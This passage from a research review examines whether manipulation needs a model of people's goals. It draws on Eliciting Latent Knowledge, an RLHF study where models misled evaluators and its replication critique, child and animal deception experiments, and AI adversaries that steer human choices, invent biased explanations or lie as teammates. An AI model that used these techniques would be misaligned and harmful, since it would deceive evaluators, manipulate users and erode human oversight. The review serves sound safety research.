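Ratings can also favour a system that does contain a model of the evaluator. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show after a series of actions. A planner then looks for actions that lead to good-looking footage, but some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The predictor may contain the information that the tampering will happen, so people would like a way to extract it.

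Suppose they train a further component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether a diamond in a vault is safe, using examples simple enough that people know the right answer. At least two kinds of reporter would answer all of those examples correctly. A *direct translator* finds the answer in the predictor's representation of events and puts it into words. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the predicted footage would conclude and gives that as its answer.

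The two give different answers only when the footage misleads people. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing an old picture of it, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Training can't easily distinguish them, because the people who provide the answers would be fooled in those cases.

One suggestion for discouraging the human simulator was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator uses only the footage. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible, then answers as if that situation were real. Its answers would vary more without being any more truthful. In 2024, Lang and colleagues still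 described the problem of finding out what a system itself knows as unsolved.

A human simulator has an observation model and an inference model but doesn't need a goal model. It gives the same answer whether the viewer owns the diamond or hopes to steal it. However, it only confirms a false belief that the footage has already caused, so it supports the sufficiency claim less than it seems to. The planner causes the tampering because it searches for footage that people would like. The scenario therefore requires information about what people want, though not in the component that answers their questions.

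This remains a thought experiment. It would be hard to tell from ratings alone whether a real model works this way, because both kinds of reporter give the same answers to every question the evaluators can answer correctly.

### Error rates of real evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judge a language model's output before and after such training. In one task, the model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

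Human ratings are expensive, so the researchers trained the models on automatic substitutes. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded the model when its program passed two simple tests, because a pilot study showed that people mostly relied on simple tests. In the table, a "wrong output accepted" is a wrong output that an evaluator judged correct, counting only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

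| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved of the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. In the first setting, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They put in at least as much effort as before, using the full three minutes on the questions both times and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Models trained on true correctness misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed rewards were responsible.

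Wen and colleagues present these results as a side effect of standard training, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training was far from standard. They inspected the code and found that the reward models for the questions were not given the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The language model being trained received a passage cut so short that, by another language model's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from it. When Chandna and colleagues reran this training, the model learned to choose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

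They then repeated the Chatbot Arena setting with a newer model, the full passages and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign of the model learning to increase its reward at the expense of correctness. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the original model didn't learn to answer correctly, but some other change seems to have stopped accuracy from falling.

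The replication covers only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators, so nobody has measured how often people accept the corrected model's wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues found cut-off text in roughly a third of the programming prompts too, but didn't retrain that model. They don't dispute that training on feedback can create an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues told them that the reward models' limited information was part of the design, and that real evaluators often lack information too.

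Chandna's criticism is persuasive about how common the problem is, and the figures in the table should not be taken as estimates for ordinary RLHF. But the faults also make the question-answering experiment a fairly clear case of selection without knowledge. The model usually couldn't determine which answer was true, and its reward usually didn't depend on it, so training made the arguments sound more convincing, which could still earn a reward. Human evaluators who had the passage then accepted more wrong answers. They were as wrong as if they had been deceived, although the model doesn't meet the usual definition of deception because it had no contrary belief.

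The model also didn't have to find out what its evaluators wanted, because Wen and colleagues asked them only whether each output was correct and paid them more for getting it right. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read than the original model's. Chandna and colleagues think a tight limit on length may be part of the reason. Hard-to-read code made errors harder to find, which helped the model with evaluators who had to judge only correctness. Someone who had to maintain the code would probably have immediately rated it lower for being hard to read.

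## Children and animals that hide, block and mislead

A system can mislead its evaluators without any model of them, so misleading behaviour alone doesn't show what knowledge produced it. Psychologists face the same difficulty with young children and animals, who can explain their tricks poorly or not at all. Some of their experiments distinguish knowing what a rival can do from knowing what the rival sees or believes.

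### Locking a box and pointing to the wrong one

A child who has hidden a sweet in one of two boxes can try to keep a competitor from finding it by locking that box, which is restriction, or by pointing to the empty one, which is deception. Locking the box requires only a capability model, because the lock works whatever the competitor believes. Pointing works only if the competitor notices the gesture, takes it as information about the sweet and acts on it. The child therefore has to predict what the competitor will believe, or at least know from experience that people look where someone points.

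*The development of deception in young children* (Sodian, 1991) reports three experiments in which children aged three to five played a hiding game against a competitor. Children under about three and a half consistently failed to mislead the competitor by pointing, even when conditions made it easy. Three- and four-year-olds also found deceptive pointing and lying significantly harder than matching "sabotage" tasks, in which they could physically block the competitor from the reward. Sodian took this as a sign that three-year-olds don't yet have the concept of a false belief.

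*Out of sight or out of mind* describes a similar divide in autism. Participants with autism enjoyed hiding an object from sight in a game, but did not treat the game as a way to keep information from the other player. For example, a player who closes one fist over a penny but leaves the other hand open hides the penny but reveals where it is. Participants with an intellectual disability and the same or a lower mental age did understand that the game was about information, so general ability doesn't explain the difference.

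The comparison between sabotage and deception is imperfect because children are used to pointing at things to show people where they are. To mislead someone by pointing, they must suppress this habit as well as predict a belief, whereas locking a box involves no such habit. *The Role of Inhibitory Processes in Young Children's Difficulties with Deception* (1998) tested this explanation in three studies. Three-year-olds often deceived when they could use an arrow or a misleading picture, but failed when they had to point. Sodian's result therefore probably understates how much three-year-olds know about misleading people.

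Other researchers put the age lower still. *Small-scale deceit* reports that children of two and a half already use several strategies that exploit the fact that other people can hold false beliefs. Nautilus' *Babies learn the art of deception before their first birthday* describes a survey in which the parents of more than 750 children reported that about a quarter of the children had deceived someone before ten months. But the survey counted withholding information as deception, and a baby who has lost a toy by showing it to someone may simply stop showing it.

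### Teaching honest children to lie

If children deceive because they understand belief, teaching them about belief should make them deceive more. *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015) tested this with three-year-olds. The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others' Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* describes the game the children played. A child hid a candy under one of two cups while the researcher wasn't looking. The researcher then asked where it was and looked under the cup the child indicated, so a child who told the truth lost the candy.

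The researchers randomly assigned 42 children who had told the truth on all ten rounds to six sessions of training, either in theory of mind or in reasoning about quantities. In one theory-of-mind exercise, children discovered that a pencil box didn't contain pencils, then had to work out what someone else would expect to find in it. After the training, the theory-of-mind group lied more than the control group, which had practiced reasoning about quantities, and the difference lasted for more than a month.

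In *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) report that the control group, like the trained group, lied more and more over six days of testing after the training. *Young children discover how to deceive in 10 days* (2018) found that practice alone can be enough for children to discover deception. Children just under three played ten rounds a day against an adult. They hardly deceived at all at first, but by the tenth day most did so systematically. According to Quartz's *Psychologists say kids with the skills to succeed in life are better*, the slowest group still lied only 41% of the time at the end, while the fastest had higher scores for theory of mind and executive function (skills such as self-control).

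In the 2015 game, a child could win by noticing that the researcher always looks under the cup the child points to. A child could build this response model after losing a few candies, without considering what the researcher believes. The training study suggests that a response model doesn't fully explain the children's success, because the pencil boxes used in training taught them nothing about how the researcher chooses cups. Children seem to learn to deceive faster with an inference model, but most may eventually learn by keeping track of how the adult responds.

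Which part of theory of mind matters is less clear. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, tested 97 children three times, about four months apart. Understanding that people can want different things predicted later lying, as did understanding that people know only what they have had access to, but understanding false belief did not. The result about access fits an observation model. The result about wants is harder to reconcile with the claim that a model of perception and action is enough, because it links lying to a simple goal model. That link is only a correlation, since the study did not train children to understand wants and then test whether they lied more.

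Some lies depend more obviously on what the listener wants. Gao and colleagues gave nine- and ten-year-olds a disappointing present and selected 66 who did not pretend to like it. About half then spent four weekly sessions discussing stories about misunderstanding, persuasion, double bluff and jokes. In one exercise, they considered what a character could do or say to change another character's state of mind. Two weeks after the sessions, these children were more likely than a control group to tell a kind lie about a present, though the effect had disappeared six months later. Such a lie is kind only if the giver wants the child to like the present, which children can safely assume about nearly everyone who gives them something.

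### Chimpanzees that take the hidden route

In *Chimpanzees deceive a human competitor by hiding*, Hare, Call and Tomasello (2006) put a man in a transparent booth with a piece of banana on either side. A chimpanzee could approach either piece and reach for it through a hole, but the man could pull it away. Eight chimpanzees took part. In every condition, the man could see one side less well than the other.

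| Difference between the two sides | Approaches on the less visible side | Chimpanzees that chose it on their first approach |
|---|---|---|
| Man faces one side, back to the other | 81% | 6 of 8 |
| The same, repeated in a later session | 79% | 5 of 8 |
| Man's face towards one side, chest towards the other | 67% | 6 of 8 |
| Opaque panel on one window, the other clear | 71% | 7 of 8 |
| Two opaque barriers on one side, none on the other | 80% | 6 of 8 |
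| Solid barrier on one side, barrier with a gap on the other | 77% | 7 of 8 |

The preference for the opaque panel was not significant across the whole group, partly because two chimpanzees avoided the panel even when the booth was empty. The first approaches matter most, because the chimpanzees had not yet been able to learn which side worked in that condition. They kept hiding even in the three conditions (face against chest, the single panel and the barrier with a gap) where the man removed the food whichever side they chose.

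Some chimpanzees also seemed to hide that they were hiding. In about 15% of the trials in the first two tests, they walked one to three metres away from the food, then came back by a route the man couldn't see. None did this when the booth was empty, or in the third test, where barriers already hid their movements.

It's debatable whether this is deception. A man who doesn't see a chimpanzee coming is ignorant, but he doesn't have to believe anything false. Hare and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether the chimpanzees were withholding information or, by walking away first, giving a false impression of where they were going. Chimpanzees have done badly on tests of belief. Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) recount that they failed a nonverbal false-belief test that five-year-olds passed easily. The hiding experiments are therefore better evidence of an observation model than of an inference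 model.

Melis, Call and Tomasello (2006), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) conceal visual and auditory information from others*, extended the result from sight to sound. Chimpanzees could reach for food through one of two tunnels, and they preferred an opaque tunnel to a clear one. When both tunnels were clear but the human was looking away, they preferred a silent tunnel to one that made a loud noise when opened.

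### Knowledge of sight or rules about faces

Another explanation is that chimpanzees know nothing about sight and follow rules about behaviour, such as "don't approach food that a rival is facing". Hare and colleagues cite Povinelli and Vonk's 2003 paper in this dispute. They also cite Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli's suggestion that competing chimpanzees simply like to eat near barriers. On this reading, the animals have a response model, since they can predict what a rival will do from its posture or position without attributing any experience to it.

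Hare and colleagues designed several of their tests to rule out simple rules the chimpanzees might have been following. The chimpanzees showed no preference between two barriers that were both too small to hide them, even though the experimenters rewarded them for choosing the larger one. If they simply liked barriers, they should have preferred the larger. They also chose a solid barrier over one with a gap, although they could lose sight of their rival's face behind either. If they were following the rule "take a path on which you can't see your rival's face", both barriers should have suited them equally well.

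One can always propose a more complicated rule. Tomasello and Call (2006), in *Do chimpanzees know what others see*, object that such explanations seem ad hoc, and that there is rarely evidence that the animals have had the experiences needed to learn the rule. This is fair, but it doesn't show that the rules are false. A better test would give the animal a cue whose connection with sight it could have learned only through its own experience of looking.

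*An avian perspective on simulating other minds* traces one such test to a proposal by Heyes. Chimpanzees would wear two pairs of goggles, one transparent and one opaque, that they could tell apart only by colour. Experimenters would then observe how the chimpanzees behaved towards others wearing each pair. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* (Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner, 2016) used peepholes instead. Each raven looked through a hole while a person buried cheese in the next room, then went in to find it. Nine of the ten ravens learned to do this, and the other was afraid of the holes.

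Later, each raven stored its own food while the windows between the two rooms were covered and one peephole was open. A loudspeaker in the next room played another raven's calls and wingbeats, but no bird was there, so the raven had no gaze to react to. It still hid its food faster, and went back to improve its hiding places less often, than when it could hear a real raven but the peepholes were closed. Its behaviour did not differ significantly from when another raven could watch through an open window, although the difference in speed was close to significant (p = 0.08), and nine birds are too few to show that the conditions were equivalent.

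The ravens seemed to know that another raven could see in, but not which parts of the room it could see. Only one peephole was open at a time, which left part of the room out of view, but the birds did not reliably store food there. They made an average of 2.78 stores out of view and 1.78 in view, which was not a significant difference.

### A simulated jay with no model of other birds

Scrub jays often move their food after another bird has watched them hide it, as one would expect if they knew what the other bird had seen. *Corvid Re-Caching without 'Theory of Mind'* (van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk, 2012) describes a computer program that does the same thing without representing what other birds see or know. In the program, an onlooker makes the simulated jay stressed, and stress makes it store food and move it around more. It then remembers many hiding places that are now empty.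 When it returns alone and finds nothing in some of these places, it becomes more stressed and moves more food.

The simulated jays matched real ones in two experiments. They moved more food if another bird had watched, and more still if that bird was dominant, although the program kept no record of who had been watching. The match is less impressive than a successful prediction, because van der Vaart and colleagues had adjusted three settings to fit the real birds' behaviour. But they also published predictions that other researchers could test, including that any source of stress should make jays move more food.

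Thom and Clayton (2013), in *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress*, tested whether stress could explain re-caching in eight jays. They first repeated the original finding using a single tray, where the jays hid some nuts in front of another bird and some in private. The jays later picked out a higher proportion of the nuts they had hidden in front of the other bird. General stress about the tray couldn't explain this choice, because the two sets of nuts were side by side. Thom and Clayton then secretly removed all the nuts the jays had hidden, about 14 on average, and gave them new ones. The jays avoided the robbed tray but did not store more food overall.

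This is good evidence against the stress explanation, though a study of eight birds could miss a small effect. The jays could still be following a simpler rule of moving whatever they hid while another bird was there. *After 150 years of watching* points out that the rule-based and perspective-taking explanations both depend on the same experience, since a jay must store food and lose some of it before it learns to take precautions.

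The dispute matters to the sufficiency claim because each explanation gives the animals a different model. Animals that understand sight have an observation model, while animals that follow rules have something closer to a response model. If they follow rules, the experiments support the claim only if a "model of action" includes predicting what a rival will do. Neither explanation requires the animal to work out what the rival wants.

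### Rivals that always want the food

The animals didn't have to work out the rival's goal because it never changed. The researcher in the candy game always looked for the candy. After every trial, Bugnyar and colleagues let other ravens in to search for the stored food. Because the chimpanzees were used to people who shared, Hare and colleagues first had to teach them that the man would compete for the food. Before the tests, he pulled the food away whenever a chimpanzee approached, and seven of the eight gave up after an average of 13 trials.

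If the man had wanted to share the food, a chimpanzee with the same knowledge of what he could see should have approached in full view instead of hiding. One of the eight chimpanzees, an adult male called Robert, hid at first in each session but then displayed in front of the man or begged for the food. He hid in only about half of his approaches.

In a 1979 experiment by Woodruff and Premack, described by Hare and colleagues, the rival's intentions were less predictable. Four chimpanzees had learned to show people where food was. One person then shared the food they found, while another, who wore a mask, kept it. Only two of the chimpanzees learned to stop helping the masked person, after dozens of trials. The need to tell the two people apart may not be the only reason this task was harder, since the chimpanzees also had to withhold a signal they had learned to give.

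Call and Tomasello (2008) describe two ways to predict what someone will do. The first is to remember what they did before, which works when a similar situation comes up again. The second is to work out what they are trying to achieve, which also works in new situations. When a rival always wants food, both methods give the same prediction, so an experiment on hiding can't show which one the animal uses.

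Some experiments with children vary the relationship between the players, but they don't solve this problem. In *Children's Understanding of Cognitive Cuing* (Sodian and Schneider, 1990), children could hide an object under labels that made it hard for a competitor to find or easy for a partner to find. Very few four-year-olds, half of five-year-olds and almost all six-year-olds chose the labels appropriately. But the competitor and the partner both wanted to find the object, so only the child's own aim changed. Tsoi, Hamlin and colleagues (2021) similarly asked four-year-olds to plant a false belief in order to win some stickers either alone or jointly.

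Animals can track what others want as it changes, at least in some settings. Bugnyar and colleagues cite experiments in which male Eurasian jays predicted which food their mates would prefer, but only if they had seen what the mates had just eaten. They also cite Schmelz and colleagues' finding that chimpanzees predicted a competitor's preference would match their own. A chimpanzee that relies on its own preference doesn't have to learn its rival's goals, but it will make mistakes when the rival has different tastes.

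## Adversaries trained on records of human choices

Call and Tomasello describe two ways to predict what people will do, one of which is to remember what they did before. Software can do this on a much larger scale than a chimpanzee, and can learn a response model from thousands of recorded choices with no description of what the people wanted. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan tested whether such a model is enough to steer people.

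### One network to predict people, another to steer them

In the first of the method's two stages, Dezfouli and colleagues train a recurrent neural network on records of people doing a task under ordinary conditions. The network keeps a running summary of what has happened so far. After each choice, it updates the summary with what the person did, what reward they got and what they see next, then gives a probability for each action they might take. *Models that learn how humans learn* (Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues, 2019) had used networks of this kind to study how people with and without depression make decisions. The *Supplementary Information* to the 2020 paper lists only three to ten units for the networks that imitate people, so three to ten numbers have to summarise a person's whole history in the task.

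In the second stage, another program, the adversary, practises on the network. The adversary decides which rewards or events to present, the network responds as a person probably would, and the adversary scores when the response suits it. Training takes hundreds of thousands of steps, far too many for real people. If π(a | h) is the probability that the network gives to action a after history h, the adversary looks for the way of choosing rewards and events that maximises

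E[Σ r(aₜ)], where each action aₜ is drawn from π(· | hₜ).

Here r is the adversary's score, which in some tasks also depends on what the adversary did. Nothing in the formula represents what the person values.

When a real person plays, the network no longer makes choices. It only updates its summary from the person's choices, and the adversary uses that summary to choose its next action.

### Hiding half of the rewards

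In the simplest experiment, people chose between two squares 100 times. A smiley face meant they had won a cent, and a sad face meant they had won nothing. Before each choice, the adversary set whether each square would pay. It was trained to get people to choose one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game. The 157 people who played against it chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 50% for someone choosing at random.

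The adversary managed this because a reward counts towards the 25 even if the person never finds it. Suppose the network predicts a 90% chance that the person will choose the target next. If the adversary puts a reward on the other square then, the person will probably never see it. If it assigned every reward at such moments, the person would find on average 22.5 of the target's 25 rewards but only 2.5 of the other square's.

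Dezfouli and colleagues ran simulations to see what else the adversary had learned. It put rewards on the target often at first, then less often once the player had settled there, which saved rewards for later. If the player strayed, it put more rewards on the target for a while. Some simulated players tended to go straight back to the target after trying the other square and winning nothing. The adversary put a reward on the other square for the turn when they were likely to go back.

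The players drew a sensible conclusion from misleading evidence. The squares paid equally often overall, but the players saw the target pay more often.

A fitted network isn't necessary for this result. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) launched a competition to compare quantitative models of choice with psychological rules of thumb as ways of biasing people in this game. The network that imitated people had learned from 484 players in Dan and Loewenstein's published data. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, entered hand-written rules based on the idea that people like regularity. The rules place rewards on the target in a predictable pattern, with gaps that slowly grow. If the player tries the other square, the pattern stops until the player is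 choosing the target consistently again. Players chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost the same as with Dezfouli's adversary, though the two studies used different groups of people.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that both versions of their rules beat every other entry. Technion UK (2025) instead reports that the most effective schedule was built on a quantitative model called CATIE. The claims probably concern different tracks, since the competition separated schedules fixed in advance from those that reacted to the player. Either way, in a game this simple, one correct generalisation about how people respond can apparently work as well as a trained network.

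People differ in how easily an adversary can steer them. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues used networks of only four units to analyse adversarial versions of two of Dezfouli's tasks, and classed 36% of people as resistant. How people behaved beforehand predicted their susceptibility fairly well (a correlation of −0.60). In the game with two squares, the adversary changed how people responded when no reward appeared, but had no significant effect on how they responded to rewards.

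### Mistakes and investments

The second task tested self-control. People had to press a key when they saw a common signal and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary set the order of the 350 signals, nine-tenths of which had to be common. It spread the rare signals through the task but put more of them near the end, when people in the records had made more mistakes. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The effect was small, but the adversary could change only the order and received no information about the person playing.

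The third task was an investment game with ten rounds. In each round, a person received 20 units, worth a cent each, and could hand some of them to a partner. The experimenters tripled whatever the person handed over, and the partner decided how much to give back. Dezfouli and colleagues trained two adversaries to play the partner, one of them to earn as much as possible. That adversary repaid generously at first to gain the person's trust, then cut its repayments sharply and gave nothing back in the last round.

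The other adversary tried to make the two players' total earnings equal. If the person hands over x units, the adversary can keep at most 3x and the person still has 20 − x, so equal earnings in a round are impossible when x is below 5. This adversary therefore used much the same technique as the selfish one, making large early repayments to people who invested little so that they would invest more later.

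| Task | People in the records | People tested | What the adversary controlled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a square | 484 | 157 | When each square paid, with 25 rewards on each | Target chosen 70% of the time, against 50% by chance |
| Press or hold back | 770 | 139 | The order of the signals | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 in random order |
| Invest, selfish partner | 232 | 209 | Share repaid, from none to all in steps of a quarter | Partner earned more than with random repayments |
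| Invest, fair partner | 232 | 155 | The same | Smaller gap in earnings than with random repayments |

All four differences were significant at p < 0.001.

### False explanations and a lying teammate

In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) used a similar method on people taking advice from an AI system. Participants decided, for example, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend. They saw the system's recommendation and an explanation that scored how much each fact about the case had contributed to the recommendation. Li and Yin trained a small network on data from 272 people to predict the final decision from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. It was right 65% to 79% of the time.

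Li and Yin then invented new explanations. They started with random scores and adjusted them until the network predicted the decision they wanted, requiring only that the scores still favoured the system's recommendation overall. They wanted people to make prejudiced decisions, such as predicting high incomes for men and low incomes for women, or predicting that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. Two other tasks asked people to spot biased and toxic text.

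In three of the four tasks, people who saw the invented explanations showed a significantly larger gap between groups on one of the two error measures than people who saw explanations from standard methods. The larger gap was in false positives when they judged incomes and reoffending, and in false negatives when they judged biased text. For toxic text, the best result was marginal (p < 0.1). This effect is worrying, but the control is not precise. When Li and Yin aimed for accurate decisions instead, the same method made people significantly more accurate in three of the four tasks.

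Participants rated the invented explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the standard ones, and Li and Yin conclude that people generally didn't notice anything wrong. This is plausible, but the ratings are indirect evidence, because each person saw only one kind of explanation and none of the ratings covered whether someone had tampered with it.

In Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues' *Learning to Lie* (2025), teams of three students played 25 rounds of trivia with a hostile AI assistant. In each round, they discussed everyone's answers, then each student divided influence points among the team members and the assistant. The team scored the points given to whoever was right. For ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. In each of the other fifteen, it decided whether to lie. When it lied, it backed the answer of the student who had been most accurate so far,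 provided that answer was wrong.

To choose its moments, the assistant had to predict how the students would divide their points. One version used a cognitive model, adapted from earlier research, in which trust depends on how often someone has been right and wrong. This is close to an inference model, because it describes how people turn a track record into a belief about reliability. The other used a response model, a neural network fitted to how people had divided their points.

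The 13 teams that faced the network did significantly worse than they had before the attack (p < 0.01). The 12 teams that faced the cognitive model also did worse, but the drop was not significant (p = 0.12). The difference between the two attacks was significant (p < 0.05).

I would not read this as

 a clean win for response models over inference models, because the two attackers also differed in how far ahead they planned and in exactly what they tried to maximise. Musaffar and colleagues also had no assistant that lied at random, so some of the harm might have required no model of the students at all.

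### Goals in the records

The main objection to all this evidence is that a response model implicitly includes people's goals. People chose squares because they wanted cents, so a network that predicts their choices must have learned something about what they wanted. In *Predicting human decision making in psychological tasks with recurrent neural networks*, Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi (2022) say that sequences of human decisions usually involve beliefs, desires and intentions, and they predict such sequences with a recurrent network.

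To see how far the objection is right, suppose the experimenters had paid a cent for each sad face instead of each smiley. The records would show people returning to whichever square gave sad faces, and the adversary would learn to show sad faces on the target, without any change to either program. But an adversary trained on people who wanted smileys would probably drive players paid for sad faces away from the target. The records therefore contain information about people's goals, and the method depends on it.

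An adversary needs information about how the player learns and when it is likely to switch, as well as what it is after. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the reward from each action and favours the one with the higher estimate. This adversary got Q-learning to choose the target 73.4% of the time, but got the network that imitated people to do so only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained for people got Q-learning to choose the target only 55.2% of the time. Q-learning pursues rewards, just as the human players did, so if information about the player's goal were enough, each adversary should have done well against both.

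Someone who wants an explicit goal model can try to work backwards from behaviour, which AI researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. The usual starting point is to assume that people tend to choose what they value, with some mistakes. Suppose a cook makes soup on 73% of days and salad on the rest. A common formula is

P(soup) = exp(βu) / [exp(βu) + 1],

where u is how much more the cook values soup than salad, and β is how reliably they choose what they value. A probability of 73% means that βu is about 1. The cook could have a preference of 1 and a reliability of 1, or a much weaker preference of 0.25 and a reliability of 4. They could even prefer salad (u = −1) and tend to choose the wrong dish (β = −1). The records determine only the product.

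Armstrong and Mindermann proved a much more general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They model a person's behaviour using a reward function R, which represents what the person values, and a planner p, which turns those values into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. An observer can learn at most the policy, and for any reward function, some planner would produce exactly that policy. Even an observer who knew what someone would do in every situation therefore couldn't determine their preferences from that alone.

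Some of the simplest explanations of a person's behaviour are absurd, so choosing the simplest one doesn't solve the problem. For example, the person could be perfectly rational and value doing exactly what they do, or perfectly irrational and value the opposite. To rule these out, an observer has to make an assumption about how rational people are, which can't come from the behaviour itself. Reddy and colleagues had a small version of the same problem, because they had to collect players' goals before they could estimate what the players misperceived.

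In Shani-Narkiss's study, players who divided their choices fairly evenly between the squares earned 28 rewards on average, while the others earned 24.6. The others may have enjoyed following a pattern and given up a few cents for it, which would fit the researchers' view that people value regularity. Or they may have wanted only money and taken the pattern as a sign that more was coming. Their choices would be the same in both cases, but only in the second would they be making a mistake by their own standards.

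A helper would need to know which of these combinations of values and rationality is true, but the adversary needs only π, because its calculation uses nothing else about the person. If two people differ in values and rationality but have the same π, the same rewards will steer both equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann's result therefore makes it harder to learn what people want from records of their behaviour, but doesn't protect them from someone who uses those records to steer them.

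### What this means for the sufficiency claim

If a model of action includes predictions of what people will do, these experiments strongly support the claim that a model of perception and action is enough to manipulate people. The adversaries steered real people, within fixed limits, without an explicit model of their goals. But the tasks were short, the stakes were mostly cents, and in each task the adversary controlled something that directly affected the result.

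A response model is also less reliable outside the conditions in which people produced the records. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small partly because an adversary tends to create situations that rarely arise in ordinary play. In the game with two squares, the adversary led the network that imitated people to choose the target square 76.4% of the time, but led people to choose it only 70% of the time, though a difference between the groups of players may explain some of the gap. A change in what people want could make the model even less reliable, as with the host whose next hundred guests have different aims.

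If "action" covers only what people can do, none of these experiments shows that a model of perception and action is enough to steer them. Such a model might predict that players would come to believe the target paid better, but predicting that they would therefore choose it requires assuming that they want to be paid. That assumption is safe in these games because nearly all players share that goal, but it is still a fact about goals. The response model learns it implicitly from the recorded choices.

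Leaving a model of users' goals out of an assistant therefore does little to prevent manipulation if the assistant can keep records of what its users do, as assistants that learn from behaviour must. Those records can be enough to influence what a user does next, even if they may not be enough to infer what the user wants.

### When the decision maker knows

In *Decision-aid or Controller?*, Xu and Dean (2023) study theoretically how much an algorithm can control someone through recommendations alone, and what changes when that person becomes aware of it. They call the person a judge, but the analysis also applies to a loan manager or a doctor.

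The first case is a judge who follows a fixed rule. For example, a loan manager who hears that an applicant has an 80% chance of repaying treats it as 67%, because people tend to underweight high probabilities. An algorithm that accounts for this can report 94%, and the manager will act as though the chance were 80%. The algorithm can always get the target decision from such a judge, unless no recommendation would lead to it.

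The algorithm can learn the judge's rule while giving only honest advice. In Xu and Dean's main example, this works if the cases are varied enough and include two that look the same to the judge but receive different recommendations. Such pairs arise naturally when the algorithm uses more information than the judge does. A record of truthful advice therefore doesn't rule out later steering, and the algorithm may have learned how to steer the judge while building that record.

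Now suppose the judge departs from the algorithm's target on purpose, to get a more lenient decision. In the example below, the true value and the algorithm's target are both always 0.5. The judge wants to double the odds, which gives 0.67. The judge and the algorithm take turns adjusting.

| Step | Who adjusts | Algorithm's recommendation | What the judge does to the odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
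| 1 | Neither; the advice is honest | 0.50 | Doubles them | 0.67 |
| 2 | Algorithm | 0.33 | Doubles them | 0.50 |
| 3 | Judge | 0.33 | Multiplies them by 4 | 0.67 |
| 4 | Algorithm | 0.20 | Multiplies them by 4 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Judge | 0.20 | Multiplies them by 8 | 0.67 |

At step 3, the judge works out how the algorithm has shaded its advice and recovers the truth. The algorithm can regain control only by shading more, so its recommendations fall towards zero and eventually give the judge almost no information.

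Xu and Dean show that if both sides anticipate all this from the start, the algorithm can in effect convey to the judge only which of a few ranges contains the true value. The more the two sides disagree, the fewer ranges there can be, and with extreme disagreement the algorithm gives the same recommendation in every case.

A simpler version shows why. Every true value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the judge wants a decision 0.1 higher than the algorithm does. If the judge believed exact recommendations, the algorithm would lower each one by 0.1, so the judge can't believe them. But the algorithm can credibly say "below 0.7" or "above 0.7", which lead the judge to choose 0.45 and 0.95. When the true value is 0.6, the honest statement leads to a decision 0.15 too low for the algorithm, and the false one would lead to a decision 0.35 too high, so the algorithm has no reason to lie.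 With this much disagreement, the algorithm can't credibly distinguish more than two ranges.

The judge's average decision in this example is 0.6, the same as if he knew every true value. His awareness stops the algorithm from shifting his decisions in its favour overall, but he makes each decision with less information than an honest adviser would have given him.

Xu and Dean have not tested this on people, and they do not say how a judge would discover the steering. Musaffar's students gradually gave the network-based attacker's answers fewer points, but by then it had already lowered their scores. Li and Yin's participants showed no sign of suspicion. George and colleagues propose that auditors look for steering by checking behavioural logs for signs that a user's response to missing rewards has drifted outside the normal range. That would help only where someone independent can see the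 logs.

The result also assumes that the judge and the algorithm both know how their preferences differ. A record of past decisions was enough against an unaware judge. With an aware judge, the algorithm also has a model of the judge's goals, much as Dragan's robot relied on what its observer wanted once the observer had begun to learn its tricks.

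## A sender who does not know what the receiver wants

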